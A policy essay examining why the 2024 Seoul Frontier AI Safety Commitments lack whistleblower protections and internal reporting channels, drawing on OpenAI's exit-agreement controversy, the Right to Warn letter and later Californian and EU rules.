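# Whistleblower protection and internal reporting channels missing from the Seoul AI safety commitments

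## What the Seoul commitments say about internal accountability

On 21 May 2024, as South Korea and the United Kingdom opened an international AI safety summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies made voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or the Seoul commitments. Each company agreed to assess whether its most capable models could cause severe harm, to decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do both. The companies also promised to be accountable for keeping these commitments, but they did not promise employees a way to report violations or protection from retaliation for reporting them.

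Two weeks after the Seoul commitments, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for whistleblower protection and internal reporting channels in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (the Right to Warn letter). European and Californian rules have since supplied some of what the commitments lacked. Whether the omission was a serious gap or a reasonable limit on a first international pledge depends partly on exactly what the companies signed.

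### Who signed, and what "voluntary" meant

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French, Zhipu.ai is Chinese, Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025, days before a follow-up summit in Paris, the British government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty. The news service MLex (2025) identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the developer Magic AI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

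The commitments were voluntary and not legally binding. The text contains no penalty or complaints procedure, and it assigns nobody to decide whether a company has kept its word. It relies on publicity instead. Companies were to show what they had done by publishing their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and they could later change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the British government's press release, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who called the commitments an important step but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary commitments. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their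 systems to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), when the magazine raised this with the responsible British ministry and asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

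Signatories have a mixed record on publishing safety frameworks, the one promise that anybody can easily check. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows twelve companies with published frameworks. Six signatories had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to meet the commitment. The Seoul text sets no consequence for this failure.

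### Three outcomes and eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The paragraphs fall under three headings, called outcomes.

Five of the eight commitments fall under Outcome 1, which concerns risk. Companies will assess the risks of their models throughout the system's life, including before deployment (I). They will set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" (II), explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III), and set out what they will do if a model reaches one (IV). Paragraph IV also contains the strongest promise in the document, that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can bring the risk back under the threshold. Companies will also keep investing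 in their ability to do all of this (V).

Outcome 2 concerns accountability and consists of paragraph VI alone.

Outcome 3 concerns openness to outsiders. Companies will publish information about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They will share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments (VII). They will also explain "how, if at all" outside actors take part in assessing the company's risks and its adherence to its own framework (VIII). Paragraph VIII lists governments, civil society, academics and the public as outside actors, but does not mention employees.

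### What a reporting channel and a protected disclosure are

Suppose a tester at one of these companies finds that a new model has crossed a threshold, but the test report sent to the company's leadership lists it as safely below. If she reports this, she is a whistleblower, meaning a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation, either to someone inside it or to an outsider such as a regulator or journalist.

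An internal reporting channel is a defined route inside the company by which an employee can raise a concern and have somebody examine it. Being free to talk to her manager is not the same thing, since the manager may have written the report she is concerned about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that Anthropic's framework, for example, promised a process for staff to report noncompliance with the framework anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it. Complaints about that officer could go to members of the board.

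Retaliation means punishing someone for making a report, such as by dismissing or demoting them, or by taking away pay or shares in the company. A company can also discourage reports in advance through a non-disparagement agreement, a contract clause that forbids a person from criticising the company.

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law, or another binding rule, forbids retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes two conditions that whistleblower laws tend to impose: the report must concern an appropriate topic, and the whistleblower must follow the established reporting procedure. Our tester could therefore be right about the model and still lose her protection by telling the wrong person or warning of a danger the law does not cover. Her employment status could also matter. Most existing protections cover all of an organisation's employees,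 but extending them to contractors and third parties may require additional channels and legal rules, which cost money.

The two things to look for in the Seoul text are a promise to set up an internal reporting channel and a promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers. A voluntary pledge could have included both, though it could not by itself have given disclosures legal protection.

### Reading paragraph VI

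Paragraph VI commits signatories to "adhere to the commitments outlined in I-V" by developing and continuing to review "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources".

The commitments' only paragraph on internal accountability does not identify anyone a worker could take a concern to, and it does not prohibit retaliation. The words "employee", "worker" and "whistleblower" do not appear in the commitments.

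A company with no reporting channel would not breach paragraph VI, provided that it had some governance framework and had given people jobs and budgets under it. One could argue that a channel is such an obvious part of any internal accountability framework that the drafters had no need to spell it out, and a company that built one could fairly present it as a way of carrying out the paragraph. But the paragraph does not require one. It gives the tester some assurance that somebody is responsible for testing and has the money to do it, but nothing to rely on if she believes that a colleague has misreported the outcome.

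The paragraph on internal accountability covers adherence to paragraphs I to V, which deal with risk, but not the promises of openness in VII and VIII. Even if "internal accountability" is read generously to include a channel for staff, the paragraph would not clearly cover a worker who complains that the company has misled the public about its safety practices.

Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI reported its progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under governance, it listed its preparedness and safety teams, a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to leadership, and a board committee with authority to delay a release. It also mentioned its investment in safeguards against insider threats, but it did not mention any reporting channel for employees. This omission is weak evidence about what OpenAI had in place, since a company may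 have a reporting policy and leave it out of a progress update. It is better evidence about the pledge, because it shows that a signatory could report on its governance under the Seoul commitments without discussing employee reporting.

Companies have addressed even the matters named in paragraph VI unevenly. Stelling and colleagues found that only Microsoft's framework explicitly designated who owned each risk, and the median company scored 20% on risk governance overall. Those scores measure what companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still listed a lack of "clear decision authority" among the weaknesses in some of the leading companies' frameworks.

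### A route for outsiders and a watch on insiders

Two promises in the preamble are more relevant to internal reporting than paragraph VI is. Both are among the eight "current best practices" that signatories affirm they will follow. One is to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The other is to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" that protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it.

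Both promises predate the Seoul commitments. The eight practices match a list that the Biden administration had obtained from American companies the year before, in the same order and largely the same words. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the July 2023 announcement, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first round of pledges. A longer version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), explains what the two phrases meant.

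"Third-party discovery" meant bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses in an AI system, including unsafe behaviour. Outsiders who find a dangerous flaw therefore have somewhere to report it and may be paid for doing so, but employees are not third parties. The scheme also covers only faults in the system, not a decision by management to release a system despite a known fault.

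"Insider threat safeguards" meant limiting access to the weights to people whose jobs require it, and running a "robust insider threat detection program". This is the only passage in the Seoul commitments about staff as people who might act on their own initiative, where they are covered as a security risk. Such a programme is justified, since a stolen model is beyond all of its developer's safeguards. As worded, the promise concerns the theft or leak of weights, so it does not license companies to look for internal critics. But the commitments contain no corresponding promise for employees who notice that their company is endangering other people.

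### The British paper of October 2023

The same pattern appears in an earlier and much longer document, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. It set out nine groups of safety practices that developers were already following or that researchers had proposed. The government called the paper a "potential menu" and stressed that it was not mandatory policy. Length may have constrained the Seoul commitments, but it did not constrain this paper, which covers details such as how long to keep usage logs.

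Its passage on accountability resembles paragraph VI but is more detailed. The paper recommends that companies commit to "robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms", which may include board approval of the company's policy on scaling up its models and "named individual accountability for key decisions". It also recommends internal checks and balances, such as separating roles within risk management, and a way for outsiders to verify that the company is following its policy. These measures clarify who makes a decision and who is accountable for it, but they don't give a worker who thinks the decision was wrong a channel for raising that concern.

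A section covers reporting, but its purpose is to let "outsiders" identify safety and security problems. They might report a broad range of problems, from ways of getting around a model's safeguards to cases in which a model acts against its users' wishes. The latter is close to what many safety researchers inside the companies worry about.

The terms "whistleblower" and "whistleblowing" appear nowhere in the paper, and no passage deals with retaliation against staff. Two passages come close to the subject. Under the heading of insider risk, the government recommends "clear reporting procedures and escalation guidelines", but as part of a programme of screening and monitoring personnel for threats to the company's security. Elsewhere it recommends open lines of communication about product security "both internally and externally". In the same sentence, it suggests that security researchers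 who report vulnerabilities should receive "legal safe harbour", an assurance that they will not face legal action for doing so. The government therefore accepted that people who report problems need protection, but it applied this idea to security researchers and not to employees with wider concerns about safety.

The paper's acknowledgements thank ten contributors, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND, and the government showed the text to the companies before publication, so the omission should not be blamed on one careless official. It is unclear from the paper whether any of them proposed a reporting channel for staff and was refused, or whether nobody raised it. Either way, the most detailed official list of safety practices available to the British co-hosts of the Seoul summit did not include one.

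### Timeline, May 2024 to late 2026

By January 2026 the position had changed enough for Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, to count whistleblower protections among the rules that developers face under Californian and EU law. The main dates are these:

- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments.
- 4 June 2024: thirteen current and former employees publish the Right to Warn letter.
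- 7 February 2025: the British government adds four more signatories.
- 10–11 February 2025: the Paris summit takes place, the deadline for publishing safety frameworks.
- July 2025: the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 2026: dismissals at OpenAI put the new protections to the test.

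## The employees' case for a right to warn

When OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, many of its former employees were under contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company. The press had revealed these contracts four days earlier. Most of the people who later wrote the Right to Warn letter came from OpenAI, and the way the company treated staff who left shaped much of their argument.

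### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper (2024), in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, described the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity.

Vested equity is the stake in a company that an employee has already earned. OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay in this form, and they tended to regard it as theirs, like salary they had already received. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but threats to take back vested equity are not. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual".

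Five days later Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, that explained how the company pressured departing employees. To keep their equity, they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and when employees asked for more time to review it, the company warned them that not signing could affect their equity.

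One former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice anyway. OpenAI had earlier said it could cancel his equity, but now told him that he might be unable to sell it. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, so employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges. People who didn't sign would be excluded from these sales. OpenAI could therefore truthfully state that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, even if the owner couldn't sell it. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

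Some of the clauses may have been narrower than they looked. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, interpreted one clause on "non-interference" as forbidding anything that would harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who later signed the Right to Warn letter, thought it only stopped people from stealing the company's business relationships, and the post conceded that he might be right. The secrecy requirement was clearer, since employees had to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever".

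### What Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he said that he urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety" in 2023, and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement.

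He estimated that he was risking about $1.7 million in equity, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives about $2 million. Shares that nobody can freely sell are hard to value, so the difference isn't very surprising.

Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, so OpenAI did not carry out its threat against him, but he had to be prepared to lose that equity to remain free to criticise the company. According to Vox, most former employees gave in to the pressure.

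His refusal freed him only from the new restrictions. The duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined still applied after he left. He could say he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he could not freely disclose everything that led him to this view.

### How OpenAI backed down

Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that the provision about cancelling equity should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

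Vox then obtained the incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023. They contained the 60-day rule and allowed the company to reduce any dismissed employee's equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether this contradicted Altman's apology. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of company practices and his involvement in them. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and a signature does not prove that the signer had read every clause. But if Altman hadn't noticed the terms, that is a reason for employees not to rely on senior management to catch such problems.

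On 22 May, the day after it signed the Seoul commitments, OpenAI announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It would also release former employees from existing clauses, unless the company had promised not to disparage them in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that a message sent the next day assured former employees that their vested equity was safe whether or not they had signed. The Seoul commitments did not require these changes, which OpenAI made after press reports and an uproar among its staff.

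The company had not yet promised to stop excluding people from tender offers. In a July letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked Altman to give up that power too.

### Who signed the letter

Seven of the thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic.

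The other six signed anonymously. Four of them still worked at OpenAI and two had left. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, and Kokotajlo said this was because they feared retaliation. Nanda was the only person to sign openly while employed at a frontier AI company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reports that he still works at Google DeepMind, where he runs a research team. This is some evidence that an employer will tolerate such criticism, though the letter was about the whole industry and made no specific accusation against Google DeepMind.

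The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter without signing it. Bengio had also welcomed the Seoul commitments and evidently saw no conflict in supporting both.

### The argument, step by step

The employees argue that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work, and how likely various harms are. They add that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and they doubt that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" can overcome these incentives. They give no example, but OpenAI is an obvious one. A non-profit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. When it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he was back within days and most of the board resigned.

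The companies have only weak obligations to share what they know with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The employees do not think all companies will share it voluntarily. If they are right, and governments do not oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

Events that summer gave this step some support. The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns. A company representative said it had "squeezed" the tests into a week. In the newspaper's view, this undermined a safety pledge OpenAI had made to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

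I think this is the most relevant example for judging the Seoul commitments, because it also involved a voluntary safety pledge, and the public learned of the alleged breach from people inside the company.

The timing of employees' warnings also matters. In an August letter to Altman, members of Congress Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote that OpenAI employees appeared to have raised their safety concerns publicly only after a product was released.

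The employees then say that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing their concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". This is a separate problem from non-disparagement. A former employee whom OpenAI had released from its ban on criticism could call the company reckless, but might still be unable to describe the test result that showed it.

This may explain why the public accusations were so sparse. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times report, and suggested that confidentiality agreements might be the reason. That is hard to test, since employees with nothing damning to reveal would also say little. But the one complaint held up fairly well. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety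 board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first but, as Warren and Trahan recount, later reversed its position.

Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worry the employees are not yet regulated. If no law forbids the tester's company from releasing a model that has crossed its threshold, she may be reporting a broken promise rather than a crime. The Seoul commitments added more such promises without protecting the people best placed to notice when a company broke one. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented the group for free, called employees "an important line of safety defence" that would fail if they could not speak without retribution.

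The employees do not trust companies to share information voluntarily, yet they ask the same companies to adopt four principles voluntarily. One defense of this request is that some of the promises are easier to check, since a departing employee can see whether a contract contains a non-disparagement clause. Kokotajlo and his group also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry, so they did not regard the principles as a substitute for law.

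### From the letter to the Seoul commitments

The letter does not mention the Seoul commitments, so the criticism that the commitments should have protected whistleblowers is largely an inference from comparing the two texts.

Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* did directly connect the companies' promises at Seoul with the employees' letter. It reported the employees' belief that the current voluntary arrangements would not ensure effective oversight. But even this article did not mention that the commitments lacked a reporting channel. Other critics had different complaints. Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni told TechRepublic that he had seen no mention of consequences for companies that broke their commitments.

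The comparison is still fair because the letter's four principles are also promises for companies to make. They relate to paragraphs VI to VIII of the Seoul text, which cover accountability and openness.

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and it would not retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording is broad enough to cover blocking a sale of shares as well as cancelling them. Paragraphs VI to VIII of the Seoul commitments do not deal with employees' contracts, so OpenAI could sign the commitments while its exit agreements were still in force. To prevent this, paragraph VI would have needed a promise covering new and existing contracts.

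Under the second principle, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The letter does not define "verifiably", but presumably employees should be able to check for themselves that nobody can trace a report to them. OpenAI told Computer Weekly that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline, which dated from March 2024. The hotline may have met part of the principle, though Warren and Trahan still had to ask how many reports had reached the board.

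The commitments would satisfy this principle only if paragraph VI required an internal reporting channel and paragraph VII or VIII let employees report directly to someone outside the company. Paragraph VII does promise governments more detailed information, but the company supplies it, which is little help to the tester who worries that the company's own account is wrong.

The third principle is that companies should support "a culture of open criticism" and let employees raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with the bodies just mentioned, provided that the employees protect trade secrets. This would have been a fairly small addition to paragraph VII. The paragraph already lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information, and one more sentence could have extended it to employees with a similar exception. It would be easier to tell whether a company had punished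 someone for a public comment that revealed no secrets than whether it had failed to support a culture.

The fourth principle goes furthest, because it covers confidential information. A company would not retaliate against employees who disclose such information publicly "after other processes have failed". The employees accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first. Until then, they argue, employees should remain free to go to the public.

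So if the tester's company has an adequate process, she must try it before speaking publicly; otherwise she can go public straight away. This gives companies a reason to build a good channel, since having one makes public disclosure less likely. But the letter does not define an "adequate" process or specify who decides that one has failed, so an employee and employer could easily disagree about both.

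Paragraph VII has no such provision and lets the company judge what is too sensitive to publish. To add one, the drafters would have had to limit that discretion with an exception and ban retaliation against employees who used the exception. OpenAI's spokesperson gave a reason for caution, telling Computer Weekly that unauthorised disclosures could benefit malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI.

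### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the dispute over OpenAI's contracts reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024) reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint. Their lawyers summarised the allegations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

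- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep agreements confidential even when the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to waive the compensation that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers.

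The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for the improper ones. They also wanted OpenAI to tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the SEC.

These were allegations. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and had since updated its documents. That response described current policy, but the complaint also covered agreements employees had already signed. Senator Grassley (2024), a Republican who cited both the complaint and the Right to Warn letter, asked Altman for the revised agreements and asked how often employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The Washington Post reported at the time that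 OpenAI had not yet given his staff documents they had requested.

The complaint somewhat weakens the claim that employees had no legal protection. An SEC rule already prohibited companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations, and J.P. Morgan had paid $18 million in January 2024 for breaking it. But the rule covers only reports to one agency about one area of law. It might help the tester if her company had also misled investors about the model's safety, though it would not help a colleague who thought a legal release was dangerous.

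The five senators who wrote to Altman in July also pointed out, in the letter from Senator Schatz's office, that OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct required suppliers to adopt strict policies against retaliation and to give whistleblowers channels for reporting concerns. They asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself. OpenAI replied that its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and that staff could use the anonymous hotline. So at least one of the companies at Seoul was willing to put both promises in writing and expected the same of its suppliers.

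## The case for leaving reporting channels out of the pledge

Nobody who drafted the Seoul commitments appears to have explained publicly why they omit employee reporting. It is also unclear who drafted them. A South Korean minister said in the UK Government's press release that the companies had established the commitments with the two host governments. The companies may have resisted a clause on whistleblowers, or nobody may have proposed one.

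Anyone defending the omission therefore has to piece the case together. Some of the arguments below come from people reacting to the Right to Warn letter, and the others are reconstructions of what a drafter could reasonably have said.

### Leaving the means to the companies

The commitments give companies much freedom in how they reach the three outcomes. In AGORA's copy, paragraph VI puts "including by" before the governance frameworks and roles it lists, which implies that other measures count too. On this reading, the drafters did not need to list every measure, such as a reporting channel or an audit committee.

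This argument is a reconstruction where it concerns whistleblowing, but the British government had defended the general approach. In its October 2023 paper on safety practices, it wrote that companies "will be best placed to determine" which practices applied to them, and that policies should be proportionate so as not to stifle innovation. That is sensible enough for a reporting channel, since a company with tens of thousands of staff might want an outside hotline, while a small developer might do better to name a board member everyone can call.

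But a reader can't tell whether a company has met a duty this general. The same British paper recommends defining risk thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Paragraph VI would fail that test, because two reasonable people could disagree about whether a company with no reporting channel had an adequate accountability framework.

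Paragraph VII helps only a little. It requires companies to be open about how they carry out paragraph VI, but a company without a channel can describe only its committees. OpenAI's early 2025 progress report did not mention the hotline the company said it had, so readers can't infer from an omission that a company has no channel.

The pledge does not always leave the means to companies, either. Paragraph II requires them to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. Requiring an internal reporting channel, but letting each company design it, would have been no more prescriptive. Companies' freedom to choose their means is therefore a good reason not to describe a channel in detail, but a much weaker reason not to require one.

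### Employment law in six countries

The original sixteen signatories were headquartered in six countries, and national law largely determines what an employer may do to a worker who reports a danger. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a broad 2019 EU directive that protects people who report potential breaches of EU law, whereas an American AI worker might have to frame her concern as a financial irregularity to get protection. Signatories would have had to apply a single sentence about retaliation under very different laws in each country.

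Workers also could not have enforced a commitment on reporting channels. If the tester's company dismissed her for reporting the altered test result, she could not use a summit pledge to bring a claim at a labour tribunal. The commitment might even harm her if she relied on it and then found that it had no legal force.

This argument is also mostly a reconstruction. It fits the rest of the text, which repeatedly defers to "home governments", for instance on who should have a say in setting thresholds. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi made a similar point to the one about false comfort when he doubted that any promise not to retaliate against people who shared confidential information would be credible.

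A worker could not enforce a promise of reporting channels, but the same is true of every other Seoul commitment, including the promise not to deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control. Leaving out every promise that workers can't enforce would have left no pledge. The drafters also included insider threat safeguards, even though the employment and privacy laws that limit how closely a company may watch its staff differ between countries.

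Companies don't need to wait for a legislature to remove non-disparagement clauses from their contracts, release people who have already signed them, or open an internal reporting channel. OpenAI began releasing former employees from its non-disparagement clauses two days after it signed the Seoul commitments.

The way OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism by former employees suggests what a common standard might have added. OpenAI emailed some of them that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Beth Barnes of METR, who had left OpenAI, said the legal status of her email was unclear because the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides. Jeremy Schlatter, another former employee, was free to criticise the company but had to ask for permission to reveal that the ban had existed, which he got. thezvi collected these accounts,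 along with the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper's finding that people who signed before 2019 did not reliably hear from the company but could get a release if they asked. A pledge could have required companies to give everyone a signed release, which workers could show to a court.

Barnes also gave defenders of the omission a better argument than the legal one. In her experience, the main things that stop people at AI companies from criticising them are confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. Companies may be a bit less keen to collaborate on research, or go as far as making life harder for a critic's colleagues. A ban on retaliation would catch little of this informal pressure, since much of it leaves no trace. Companies do write the confidentiality agreements, though, and can put exceptions in them.

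### The danger of leaks

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued publicly against broad disclosure in a reply to the signatories of the Right to Warn letter. He thought the spirit of the letter was sensible, but warned that confidential information from AI companies could be "outright dangerous" if it got out. In his view, the letter would in effect let safety staff release such information whenever they judged it right.

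He also worried about trust. By his account, company leaders had long tolerated and even supported employees who warned publicly about the risks of AI, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers reserved the right to share such information, he thought, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that what Achiam predicted need not happen. She said colleagues had included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launches, because they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. This is one person's experience at one company, but Achiam gave no example to support the prediction.

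The UK government's paper lends some support to Achiam's view of the danger. It notes that reports of a weakness in a model can alert attackers as well as potential victims, and that publication may not be justified if the weakness would take a very long time to fix. It also warns against publishing detailed techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities.

The letter's own limits on trade secrets and confidential information answer part of this, since they stop well short of disclosure at will.

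The letter still has two gaps. The exception for trade secrets appears in the third principle, on open criticism, but not in the fourth, on confidential information. It also covers property, but the most dangerous detail in a test report may have no commercial value. Where a company has no adequate process, the letter lets employees go to the public, restrained only by the general advice to avoid unnecessary disclosure. thezvi thought Achiam was exaggerating but still concluded that the fourth principle went too far. He preferred to leave such cases to conscience, with employees breaking the rules if the danger was grave enough and accepting the consequences. But he considered it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blackball people who raised the alarm.

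All these objections are about information leaving the company. If the tester takes the altered report to a member of the board, no outsider learns anything. Achiam wrote that whistleblower protections "have to exist in some form", and said that a promise covering discussions of risk without confidential material would have been enough. His argument justifies leaving something like the fourth principle out of the Seoul commitments, but it gives very little support to leaving out an internal channel or a promise not to punish people for using it.

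To limit the damage from reports to outsiders, the UK government had already suggested that companies give governments complete information, other developers less, and the public a general version. Paragraph VII sorts companies' own disclosures similarly, and the drafters could have done the same for employees by protecting reports to a government body before reports to a newspaper.

A good channel may prevent leaks. Transformer's reporter, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them tried an official channel without success before they approached the press. This can't show how often channels succeed, because a journalist meets only the people whose channels failed, but it suggests that executives who fear leaks have a reason to want a channel that works.

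### The companies' replies in June 2024

OpenAI answered the letter on the day it appeared. In a statement carried by Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), the company said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It cited two avenues for employees, an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) also reported both.

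OpenAI added that it had a history of holding technology back until the necessary safeguards were in place, that it supported government regulation, and that it took part in voluntary AI safety commitments. The last point is a little awkward as a reply to calls for whistleblower protection, since the newest of those commitments did not include any.

Google declined to comment to the New York Times. The closest Anthropic came to replying was Askell's remark, in her exchange with Achiam, that the company had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its scaling policy, which sets out its safeguards for more capable models.

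These replies support the argument that the pledge did not need to include what companies already provided. However, they cover only two of the sixteen signatories and show only that the hotlines existed. OpenAI did not publish its policy on raising concerns until October 2024, so in June outsiders could not see what the hotline covered or what protection it offered. OpenAI has since said that the policy covers AI safety and prohibits retaliation.

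Details of Anthropic's arrangement were scarce too. In the comments on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a forum post, one reader welcomed the anonymous reporting but asked why the company did not share more about it. Someone who appeared to be a member of staff replied that publishing the formal document would matter little compared with whether the company upheld it in practice. That is true, and a good reason not to expect too much from a sentence in a pledge, but it means outsiders have to trust that the company does uphold it.

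Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, raised the more basic objection that an employee who discovers a broken safety commitment has "no one to turn to but the company itself", and may have no anonymous way to report conduct that isn't criminal. For example, if the tester believes that a safety leader altered her results, OpenAI's committee, which is led partly by safety leaders, is not an obvious place to complain.

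A channel for raising concerns with the board is of limited use if employees risk punishment for using it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says human resources gave him an official warning for sending the board a memo, after a serious security incident, about the company's weak protection against espionage. OpenAI later dismissed him. The main official reason was leaking information by sharing a planning document with outside researchers, but he says the company told him the memo was the reason it fired him rather than just warning him. This is only his account, and he denies that the document contained anything confidential. If he is right, OpenAI punished an employee for warning its board about security, which the Seoul commitments ask companies to invest in.

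Existing reporting channels were at least as good a reason to include the promise in the text as to leave it out, because a company that already ran a hotline would have given up almost nothing by promising to keep one.

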